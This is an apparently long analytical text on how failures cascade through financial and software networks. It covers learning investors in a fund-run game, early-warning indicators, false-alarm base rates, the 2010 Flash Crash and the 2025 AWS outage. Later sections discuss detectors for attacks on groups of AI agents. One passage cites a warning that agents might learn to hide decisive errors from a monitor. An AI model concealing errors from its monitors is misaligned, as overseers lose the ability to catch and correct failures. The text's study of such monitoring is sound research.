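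The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose whether to redeem their share for 1 now or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so staying becomes less attractive as more investors redeem. If W of them redeem, an investor who stays receives

2θ (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. With θ = 0.7, staying pays 1.17 if 20 others redeem but only 0.92 if 29 do. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is always best, and above about 0.77 staying is always best. In between, theory allows two outcomes, in which either everyone redeems or everyone stays.

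One kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, and trained for 500,000 rounds. The other kind was the language model DeepSeek R1. Each of its 30 copies received a description of the game and made one decision without training on the game.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Certain payoffs, θ between 0.5 and 0.77 | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some redeem and others stay |
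| Fund pays in full with probability θ and otherwise nothing | Tend to redeem even where staying is always best | Almost the same as with certain payoffs |
| Each investor sees only a noisy private estimate of θ | Redeem more often than theory predicts if the noise is large | Close to the theoretical prediction |

The average payoff is the same in both versions, so an investor who considers only averages should behave the same way in each. The Q-learning investors behaved differently because they learned from individual payoffs. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays 1.6 on average. After each round, the algorithm moves its estimate of this value a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Five defaults in a row, each paying nothing, reduce the estimate from 1.6 to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.94, so redeeming for a certain 1 now looks better.

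A default hits all the investors who stayed, so many can reach this conclusion together. They then stay only as an occasional experiment, and do so less often as training goes on. A successful experiment also pays less than before, 1.31 instead of 2 if all 29 others redeem. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the work, Anand and colleagues contrast the Q-learning investors, who coordinate on an outcome that harms them all, with pricing algorithms that learn to collude for their own benefit.

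A response function measured while actors are still learning can mislead. With θ at 0.8, the Q-learning investors first learned to stay in the fund and later drifted back towards redeeming, although the game had not changed. The fastest learners changed back first, while the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended. An engineer who measured their response midway through training would have found almost no redemptions and might have declared the fund safe.

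Reducing the loss from a default helped more than slowing the learning. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average payoff stayed the same, the level of θ at which investors stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Anand and colleagues expect that even these investors might learn to redeem if training went on long enough.

The language-model investors received identical instructions, with the randomness setting at zero, but still formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Fewer investors redeemed when Anand and colleagues described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund. Copies of one model may therefore act differently, and a response measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

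The experiment is strong evidence that actors' positions and payoffs do not determine the outcome, because both were the same for the two kinds of investor. It is weaker evidence about the AI systems that funds use, because it tested only a very simple learning algorithm and one language model, which could not learn from one round to the next. Anand and colleagues leave groups that mix the two kinds of investor to future work.

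### When a static map still works

A static map is good enough if the cascade ends before anyone can adapt. Gai and Kapadia used this argument to justify fixed links between banks. It is weaker for software, because a program may be able to switch suppliers about as fast as an error can reach it. To judge whether a static map is adequate, the analyst can compare the time a failure takes to cross a link with the time the receiving program takes to notice and react. If errors cross in 50 milliseconds and a program checks its suppliers once a minute, the links will rarely change during the cascade. If the program checks every incoming message, it can cut the link before the error does any harm.

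A map also stays accurate for longer when links are hard to change. A bank cannot normally call in a six-month loan after a week, but it can refuse to renew an overnight loan the next morning. If changing a program's supplier takes weeks of engineering work, the program will probably keep the same supplier throughout a cascade, while an AI agent that picks a supplier for each task may switch during one. Such obstacles may only delay a change, so the analyst should redraw the map after a serious failure.

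If actors do adapt in time, the analyst can still use the original map with a model of how they adapt. For ordinary software, the rule for adapting is often in the configuration files, such as "use the backup after three errors in ten seconds". The analyst can check the rule's effect by causing the same failure twice in a test environment, once with automatic switching off and once with it on. If the losses are similar, the original map alone is adequate for that failure. The test should include the backup's normal load, because an idle copy of D would not show that D fails when C's work is added to its own.

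### Does adaptation only add a layer?

A defender of network analysis could argue that adaptation does not undermine the method, because the analyst can include both existing and possible links in the model, along with the rule by which actors switch between them. This larger model is as fixed as the original, and the analyst can simulate it in the same way.

The objection holds for the four services. When the model includes the possible link between C and D, C's switching rule and D's capacity, it correctly gives a loss of 0.19 in one case and 0.55 in the other. The same approach works for hoarding, which Gai and colleagues reduce to a threshold. It even works for the Q-learning investors, because their learning rule is one line of algebra and a simulation can follow it through all 500,000 rounds.

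However, the added layer contains the information that explains why outcomes differ. Two systems with the same existing and possible links can suffer different losses because C reacts faster in one of them. So the objection defends network models but not the claim that topology alone explains the cascade. To add this layer for the Q-learning investors, the analyst would also need the payoffs, the learning rate and how often the investors experiment, none of which appear on a map of links.

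Analysts cannot write a rule in advance for how some actors will behave. No short formula describes how a language model will react to a failed supplier, so the analyst has to run the model, and the result may change with the prompt. People who redesign their programs after a cascade are even harder to predict, because they may do something that isn't in any earlier record.

An analyst can test whether adding an adaptation rule to a static map of the links improves its predictions by fitting the rule to the first half of a record of failures and predicting the second half. The prediction should cover which links the actors dropped or added as well as the total loss, since a wrong rule can get the total right by luck. If the model with the rule does no better than the static map on the later failures, either the actors hardly adapted or the rule does not describe how they did. Comparing the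 links before and after each failure shows which explanation is more likely.

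## Looking for warning signs before a cascade

Even a model that includes adaptation shows only how far a failure would spread, not whether a system is close to a large cascade. Researchers have looked for warning signs in how slowly a system recovers from small shocks, whether its links drift away from a null model, and how information passes between its actors. Most tests use financial data, often from the 2008 crisis.

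### Slow recovery

Some systems have a tipping point, at which a small further change in conditions moves them abruptly into a different state. As a system approaches such a point, it takes longer to recover from small shocks, a phenomenon known as critical slowing down. The usual model is

dx = −αx dt + σ dW,

where x is the deviation from the normal state, α the rate of recovery, σ the strength of the shocks and dW the random shock at each moment. The variance of x is then σ²/(2α), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between x now and x a time τ earlier, is e^(−ατ).

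Suppose x is the difference between a server's queue and its usual length, measured once a minute.

| Situation | α | σ | Variance | Autocorrelation after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Slower recovery | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Larger shocks | 0.5 | 2.24 | 5 | 0.61 |

Slower recovery raises both the variance and the autocorrelation, but larger shocks raise only the variance, so an analyst looking for evidence of a nearby tipping point needs to measure both. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that changing, correlated noise can still imitate critical slowing down. This might happen if bursts of requests started to last longer. In a Hawkes model, a branching ratio that rises towards 1 is a similar warning sign.

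The warning may also come late. A standard model of an abrupt change is dx/dt = −h + 3x − x³, which tips when h reaches 2. The recovery rate is 6 when h is 0, still about 4 when h is halfway to the tipping point, and about 1.2 when h is 95 percent of the way there. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in some systems with more variables, the signs appear only very close to the tipping point.

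*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies two coupled systems and finds cases in which the upstream system shows warning signs before it tips but the downstream one does not. Similarly, a program that recovers normally from its own small errors can still fail suddenly when a program upstream of it fails, so an engineer should monitor the upstream programs as well.

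### Share prices before four crashes

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) looked for these signs in three American and two European share indexes. The researchers subtracted a smooth trend from the daily prices and calculated the variance and autocorrelation of the remainder over a moving window of 500 days. To test whether the variance and autocorrelation rose, they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of days in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. If a value rises every day, τ is 1.

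Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, the autocorrelation of the Dow Jones index rose weakly or not at all, while its variance rose strongly. The other indexes gave similar results for the crashes their data covered. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the markets were probably not near a tipping point, and that growing shocks pushed them into a crash. This matches the last row of the table above.

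They then searched 115 years of the Dow for periods in which τ exceeded 0.9 for both the variance and a related measure of slow fluctuations. They found sixteen and counted nine as correct warnings and seven as false alarms. This count is generous. One of the nine came before a 1983 crisis in Israel, and it is doubtful that a signal in an American index should count as predicting it. Two others began more than three years before the crash they supposedly predicted. Without these three, six of the sixteen warnings were right.

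Rising variance may also reflect rising prices. Guttal and colleagues appear to have measured variance in index points. If an index doubles while its typical swings stay at 1 percent, the swings double in points and the variance quadruples. Volatility, the variance of percentage returns, avoids this problem, and it did not rise consistently before every crash. For example, the Dow's volatility did not rise strongly before 2000.

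### Loops among Dutch banks

Structural indicators compare the links with a null model. For any measure X, such as the number of loops, the concentration of links or the spectral radius, the analyst calculates

z = (X − average of X in the null model) / (standard deviation of X in the null model).

For example, suppose 100 banks have 1,000 links, and 130 pairs of banks lend to each other. If the links were random, there would be about 51 mutual pairs, with a standard deviation of 7, so z is about 11. If the number of mutual pairs fell by 40 percent while the number of links stayed the same, z would fall to about 4.

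*Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks* (Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli, 2013) applied this method to end-of-quarter data on Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008. Each network had between 91 and 102 banks, with a link for every exposure of more than €1.5 million. The numbers of banks and links gave no sign of the crisis. The number of mutual pairs, relative to the number in random networks of the same size and density, fell suddenly in 2008, too late to be a warning.

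The result was different when the null model also kept each bank's numbers of lenders and borrowers. This model accounts for the fact that a bank that deals with nearly everyone in both directions has many mutual links, whatever partners it prefers. Until the end of 2004, z stayed within about 2.5 of zero. From the first quarter of 2005, mutual pairs became rarer than expected, and the gap widened until 2008. Squartini and colleagues describe this as a three-year warning, but they date the start of the crisis to August 2007, which makes the lead closer to two and a half years.

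They found an even earlier anomaly in loops of three banks, where A lends to B, B to C and C to A, with no loans in the other direction. Each bank knows about its own two loans but not the third, so it may charge too little for a risk that can return to it around the loop. Such loops were much more common than expected from the third quarter of 2000 to the end of 2004, and rarer than expected afterwards.

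The loops are hard to use as an alarm because both an excess and a shortage of them count as signs of trouble. A supervisor who acted on both would have been on alert in 34 of the 44 quarters. Squartini and colleagues also compared 16 patterns of links among two or three banks, under up to three null models, and already knew when the crisis had happened. Because the data cover only one country and one crisis, the drift does not establish how often the measure gives a correct warning, but it is a good reason to test the measure elsewhere.

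The finding about missing data is firmer. If an analyst knows only how many partners each bank has and fills in the most likely network, the warning disappears, because the filled-in network is the null model. The same would happen with programs if an engineer knew how many services each one used but not which.

### Minutes of warning in a futures market

The trading networks that Adamic and colleagues studied change much faster. From 7.2 million trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures in August 2009, they built 12,032 networks of 600 consecutive trades, covering about 41 seconds on average. One of their measures, centralization, is close to 1 when a single buyer dominates and close to −1 when a single seller does. They also measured how often a trader's partners trade with each other, how much traders with many partners trade with those who have few, and the size of the largest group in which all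 traders can reach one another by following trades from seller to buyer.

The earlier finding that network changes came before changes in volume and liquidity comes from Granger tests that used the previous twelve networks, or about eight minutes of trading. Volatility and returns helped to predict the network measures as a group, but volume and the time between trades did not.

The network measures can therefore warn of lower liquidity within minutes, which could help a program that can stop trading automatically. They have not been tested as warnings of a cascade. Adamic and colleagues repeated their analysis for May and August 2008, but none of the months they studied includes a major crash. With 12,000 observations, a Granger test can also detect an improvement in prediction that is too small to be useful.

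To test whether it mattered who traded with whom, Adamic and colleagues gave each trader random partners but kept the number of times it bought and sold. The network measures then had almost no relationship with the financial measures. This result is puzzling for centralization, which depends only on how many buying and selling partners each trader has. If the random pairing kept those numbers, centralization should not have changed, so the result needs an independent check.

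### How far information travels between interest rates

Indicators of information flow measure how much one actor's state reveals about another's. Quax, Kandhai and Sloot (2013) applied this idea to interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. They used daily prices in dollars and euros from about 1998 to 2011, for contracts lasting from one or two years to thirty. These prices served as indirect evidence about the banks. Banks use swaps of different lengths to protect themselves, so stronger dependence between banks should make the prices of those swaps depend more on one another.

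They measured the mutual information between the shortest swap and each longer one, which is the number of bits that one price change reveals about the other. They then fitted

I(i) = a + b rⁱ⁻¹,

where i is the position of the swap in order of length, a is the information that all the swaps share, b is the extra information at the start and r is the share of this extra information that survives each step. The indicator is the number of steps after which half of it is left, ln(0.5)/ln(r). If r rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the indicator rises from 3.1 steps to 6.6.

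The indicator raised an alarm when it was more than two standard deviations above its recent average. The first clear alarm came 118 trading days before the Lehman bankruptcy in the dollar market and 67 days before it in the euro market. UvA Computational Science's *information transmission a good predictor of credit crisis* therefore claims that an automatic warning was possible three to six months ahead. But the dollar alarm lasted only about 15 trading days, so a bank that relaxed when it stopped would have done so almost five months before Lehman failed. The threshold also produces a group of alarms about once every three years, far more often than collapses on the scale of Lehman's occur.

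Critical slowing down gave no reliable warning in the same data. One euro series gave an early warning with a window of about 1,000 days, but the warning disappeared with windows longer than 1,250 days. Reporting only the successful window would have been misleading. Guttal and colleagues suspect that the information measure is related to variance. If so, the measure supports their finding of rising variability but is not a separate kind of warning.

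*Information processing features can detect behavioral regimes of dynamical systems* (2017) and *Identifying early-warning signals of critical transitions with strong noise by dynamical network markers* later reused the Lehman swap data to test new indicators. Several indicators that rise before the same known event provide much less evidence than one indicator that rises before several unknown events.

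### Distorted conversations among AI agents

Existing detectors for groups of AI agents mostly examine single messages, use a language model as a judge or look for unusual patterns of communication, according to *CASPIAN* (2026). *Before Agents Speak* (2026) proposes estimating which agents are likely to fail before they exchange any messages. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines the content of messages with the network's structure while the agents are working.

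Their structural measure is the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of a link between agents i and j,

κ = 1 − W/d,

where d is the distance between the two agents and W is the average distance between their contacts, after matching the contacts as efficiently as possible. If both agents send messages to the same others in the same proportions, W is 0 and κ is 1. This can be a sign of an echo chamber. If the agents are one step apart but their contacts are three steps apart, κ is −2, and the link is a bottleneck between two groups.

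High curvature alone is ambiguous, because agents that cooperate closely also share contacts. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model on normal conversations to predict the next round's messages and curvature together. The model raises an alarm when its prediction error is unusually large.

They tested it on groups of 12 to 15 agents that worked together on long tasks, with about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 risky ones. Some risky runs contained an attack, while others had ordinary problems such as slow responses or limited memory. In the results below, accuracy is the chance that a risky run scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. Lead time is the number of rounds between the alarm and the first openly harmful content.

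| Method | Accuracy, attacks | Accuracy, ordinary problems | Lead time, attacks | Lead time, ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Graph neural network without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Content and curvature together | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method was the most accurate, but its advantage in lead time is harder to judge. Luo and colleagues ignored alarms that came before the problem began, so an always-on detector would get the longest possible lead time. One that went off at random in a third of rounds would take only three rounds on average to give its "warning". A fair comparison would set every method to the same false-alarm rate. The lead times for ordinary problems are also unclear, since Luo and colleagues report that no openly harmful content appeared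 in those runs.

On normal conversations chosen for their high curvature, the combined method gave false alarms 7 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for curvature alone. The test used only simulated conversations, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge may lack the delays, noise and human involvement of real systems. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on agents in ordinary use.

### Why most alarms are false

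Because cascades are rare, even an accurate indicator can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Let b be the share of days with a cascade, s the share of those days that the indicator catches and f the share of quiet days with a false alarm. The share of alarms that are true is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a cascade happens on one day in 1,000, and an indicator catches 90 percent of cascades but gives a false alarm on 5 percent of quiet days. Over 1,000 days, it would produce an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 50 false ones.

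| False alarms on quiet days | False alarms in 1,000 days | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 0.9 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.09 percent, or one false alarm in 1,110 quiet days. Catching more cascades hardly helps. If an indicator caught every cascade but kept the 5 percent false-alarm rate, only 2 percent of its alarms would be true.

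A test with equal numbers of risky and normal runs, like that of Luo and colleagues, makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be if risky runs were rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of risky runs and gives a false alarm in 7 percent of normal ones. In such a test, 93 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one run in 1,000 is risky, 1.3 percent of its alarms are correct.

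A weak alarm can still be useful if the response is cheap. If only 1.8 percent of alarms are true, an engineer has to investigate about 57 alarms for every cascade caught. This is worth doing if each investigation costs €1,000 and an early response saves €100,000. Stopping all trading at every alarm would probably not be worthwhile. The engineer can also wait for two indicators to agree. With two indicators like the one above, 24 percent of the joint alarms would be true and 81 percent of cascades would be caught, if the indicators' errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if both indicators measured the same price swings.

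### Testing an indicator fairly

An analyst should fix the indicator, the window, the threshold and the definition of a cascade before looking at the test data. Otherwise some indicator will appear to work by luck. If each of 20 useless indicators has a 5 percent chance of rising before a given crash, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. The analyst should also decide in advance how soon a cascade must follow an alarm, so that a crash three years later does not count as a success.

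The test period should come after the period used to choose the settings, with a gap at least as long as the moving window so that the two do not share data. The indicators in *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* (Gatfaoui and de Peretti, 2019) measure how often markets switch in and out of a network of short-term influences, and how long they stay in between. The paper divides its data into two periods and, for the first, plots the share of events caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. An analyst can choose a threshold from such a curve and apply it unchanged to the second period.

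The new indicator should also improve on predictions made from volatility alone. The analyst can fit one model with volatility and another with both measures, set them to the same false-alarm rate, and compare how many cascades each predicts in the test period. If adding the indicator does not improve the predictions, it is not worth collecting the extra data.

Real crashes are too rare to test a warning indicator precisely. An indicator that catches only half of all crashes has a one in sixteen chance of catching four in a row. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.09 percent, the analyst would need about 3,300 quiet days without a false alarm, or 13 years of trading. An engineer can collect evidence about software much faster by causing hundreds of failures in a test environment. The engineer should still measure the false-alarm rate during normal operation, because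 a test environment may lack the harmless disturbances that cause false alarms.

### When actors respond to the alarm

A published warning can change the outcome it predicts. UvA Computational Science expects that banks and pension funds would adjust their behaviour in response and make the market more robust. The indicator would then seem less accurate than it is. If ten warnings are correct and the banks prevent six of the cascades, those six warnings appear in the data as false alarms.

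Actors can also make matters worse by all responding to a warning in the same way. If a warning leads every lender to call in its loans, it may start the hoarding it was meant to prevent. Likewise, many programs may respond to one alarm by switching to the same backup, which then fails under the load. Alerting an operator first, or having the programs respond in different ways, reduces this risk.

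AI agents could learn to avoid setting off an alarm. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a monitor that decides after every step whether to let a group of agents continue. The paper warns that agents trained on similar signals might hide decisive errors from the monitor, and it recommends combining the monitor with other evidence and updating it as the agents change. An engineer can measure such effects in a test environment by running the same failures with the alarm hidden from the agents and with it visible. The hidden runs show how well the alarm predicts failures, and the difference in losses shows whether letting the agents see it helps.

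## Reconstructing a past cascade and testing the explanation

A real cascade happens only once, and its records usually fit more than one explanation. An investigator can narrow them down in five steps:

1. Fix the timeline. Convert all records to one clock, note how far each clock could be wrong, and use order numbers or message identifiers where they exist.
2. Draw the links that were active at each stage. Some links break during a cascade, and others carry a heavy load only during the recovery.
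3. Write down what contagion, a shared medium and a common cause would each predict, and compare the predictions with the records.
4. Replay the event without a suspected node or link and see whether the cascade stops.
5. State what the records cannot settle.

The predictions for step 3 differ in ways that an investigator can check.

| Mechanism | Which actors fail | Order of failures | What would stop it |
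|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion along links | Those that a failed actor can reach | Along time-respecting paths | Cutting a link on the path |
| Shared medium | Those that read the medium, linked or not | After the medium changes | Freezing the medium, for example by halting trading |
| Common cause | Those that share the faulty component | Any order | Repairing the component |

### The removal test

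Removing a suspect in step 4 usually means making it behave normally rather than deleting it. In the cable case, the engineer replays the morning with a price of €12, because deleting the pricing program would leave the shop with no price, which is a different failure.

Lawyers call something a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is harder to apply when there are two possible causes, such as a large sale and a market with few buyers.

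| Replay | If the crash needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Large sale, few buyers | Crash | Crash |
| Large sale, many buyers | No crash | Crash |
| No sale, few buyers | No crash | Crash |
| No sale, many buyers | No crash | No crash |

When a crash has two suspected causes, the investigator needs four replays: one with both causes, one without the first, one without the second, and one with neither. If the crash happens only when both causes are present, removing either one prevents the whole loss. Each is then responsible for all of it, so dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent makes no sense. If either cause is enough on its own, removing one at a time changes nothing, and an investigator who never removed both together would wrongly clear them.

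When nobody can replay the event, the next best evidence comes from similar days without a cascade and from what happened when people intervened.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, without any news to explain it. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. The regulators' commissioners expressed no view on its conclusions. Most of the times below come from the report's summary, which MarketWatch printed in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

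| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A program starts selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | A London trader, Navinder Sarao, cancels a large set of fake sell orders |
| 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange automatically halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices soon recover |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
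| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

Even this short timeline needs care, because the source for Sarao's orders gives the cancellation time as 1:40, which is Chicago time. An investigator who missed the time difference would place the cancellation 52 minutes before the program started instead of eight minutes after.

### One large sale

The seller, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed, was hedging the shares it held against a fall, rather than being forced to sell as in a fire sale. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Buyers were already scarce because worries about Greek debt had unsettled the market. The value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

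The same company had sold 75,000 contracts on an earlier day, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. This comparison supports the official account, but the speed of the sale and the state of the market both differed between the two days, so it can't show which of them mattered.

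Bad market conditions alone were probably not enough to cause the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) compares 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a very similar path during the same hour of both afternoons, except that the sudden crash and recovery happened only on 6 May.

The program's rule also created a feedback loop, because its sales added to trading volume and higher volume made it sell faster. If each contract it sold led to k contracts of trading within a minute, including the sale itself, the loop would multiply its sales by 0.09k each minute. The loop alone could therefore increase its sales only if k exceeded about 11. The published totals don't show how much trading each sale caused, so k is unknown.

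Based on the report's figures, the program seems to have fallen behind its target. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total, so the total was roughly 420,000. The program's 9% target would have been about 38,000 contracts in those three minutes alone. But it sold only about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, so the loop was probably weaker than the rule implies.

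The program then sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. The rate of selling therefore cannot explain the earlier fall in prices unless the shortage of buyers is also taken into account.

A rough removal test shows why the size of the program's effect is uncertain. In the 13 minutes before the halt, sellers who were adjusting large positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while buyers doing the same bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. Without the program's 35,000, sales would have been about 45,000, and the same buying would have exceeded them by 5,000. But buying was about ten times its usual level, perhaps because prices were so low. With only the usual 5,000 contracts of buying, the gap would have been 40,000, larger than the actual one. Other sellers might also have sold less if prices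 had not fallen.

This explanation depends little on the trading network, because the sale reached everyone through one list of waiting orders. The relevant network is therefore a star with that list at its centre, and it would have mattered little which firms bought the contracts.

### Rapid resale among fast traders

The second part of the official account covers high-frequency traders, who first accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In 14 seconds just before the halt, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this to passing a hot potato. Trading volume was high, but the waiting offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

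Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined this using the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group had room for anything close to 75,000.

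Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings changed with prices from second to second. This relationship did not differ significantly between the crash and the previous three days for high-frequency traders, but it did for market makers. They draw no causal conclusion from this, because prices and holdings affect each other. In a 2014 version of their paper, they claimed that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The abstract of the published version omits this claim.

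The fast traders could have contributed to the cascade even if their trading pattern didn't change. A program that always sells when it holds too much may be harmless until nobody else wants to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues also had no record of orders that traders cancelled before they led to a trade, so they couldn't tell from their data who withdrew first.

The resale explanation depends on how many contracts these traders were willing to hold and how quickly they sold them. It depends very little on who traded with whom, because the exchange's software paired the orders. A map of the 27,000 trades would show a dense cluster of fast traders, and an analyst might mistakenly look for a special relationship among them.

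The five-second halt is the best evidence that the cascade spread through the price itself. The halt stopped the price from moving without changing the traders or their programs, and the fall ended. By then, the fall had also spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some firms stayed out because they feared a disaster they had not heard about. With so few offers left, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, some at one cent. These firms were reacting to prices, which also fits a shared medium.

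### Broken links between markets

A third explanation depends much more on a network, but one whose nodes are markets rather than traders. Arbitrageurs link the markets. If E-minis become cheaper than SPY, a fund that also tracks the S&P 500, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the prices match. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* finds a positive but short-lived relationship between order flows in these two markets.

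A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2018), argues that a breakdown of this link made the market fragile. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen writes that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. The large seller could then rely only on buyers in the E-mini market. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen estimates that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the sale.

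The order of events is good evidence for this explanation, because a sale that hit all shares equally would not explain why some crashed before others. But the fall could also have broken the link and caused the gap. The official report suggests that prices may have moved too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

The two accounts also give the link opposite roles. In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the fall by buying E-minis and selling shares, while in the other, the trouble came from arbitrageurs trading too little. Both can be true at different moments, because a link that relieves selling pressure in one market does so by passing some of it to the other. A removal test would therefore have to compare a replay with the link working throughout and one with the link cut at 2:41, but nobody has the traders' programs needed to run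 either replay.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Sarao with spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In a related civil case, the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that he had admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. His program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. These orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders in the E-mini.

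The size of Sarao's orders supports the prosecution's account, but their position and timing weaken it. The program generally kept them at least three or four price steps away from the best offer. Aldrich and colleagues, using order records timed to the millisecond, found little or no relationship between order imbalances that far from the current price and later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. He also cancelled the main set about a minute before the steep fall began, though the orders might already have led buyers to leave.

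The court found that he had manipulated the E-mini price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, but only one of those days had a flash crash. Spoofing on this scale was clearly not enough to cause a crash on its own, though it may have been one of several necessary conditions on 6 May.

Sarao's admission settles his legal guilt but not whether he caused the crash, since he could have contributed to an imbalance without being a but-for cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), which reported his sentence of a year of home detention, said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. Like the large sale, his orders could affect others only through the list of waiting orders, so this explanation hardly depends on the network.

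### What the market records cannot settle

Some basic facts remain in dispute. Fortune (2016) reported that the Chicago exchange contested the official account. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the large seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind.

Delays in trade data offer a rival explanation for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades arrived later and later during the crash, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second halt, so the halt, the marking of late trades, or both could have caused the recovery. The regulators' staff did not consider data delays a primary factor, and Aldrich and colleagues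 call their findings on the delays preliminary.

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulated market in which a large sale can cause a crash without any news. The risk depends on how many fast traders use up waiting offers, relative to the number of slower investors. The simulation shows that the official explanation could work, but they acknowledge that other models are possible. The simulation is therefore not a replay of 6 May, which would require the programs that were trading that day.

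### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a failure began in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies. The failure disrupted services such as Slack and Snapchat on 20 October. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the record that programs use to look up the address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend.

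One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that one can continue if another fails. Two of the copies came into conflict:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
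3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one now in use. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

A dependency graph shows that both Enactors could change the same record, but not that this would cause a failure. If the slow Enactor had written its old plan a little earlier, the second Enactor would have overwritten it and the clean-up would have been harmless. With a single Enactor, this conflict could not have happened, although its failure could then have stopped all updates.

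### What the dependencies explain

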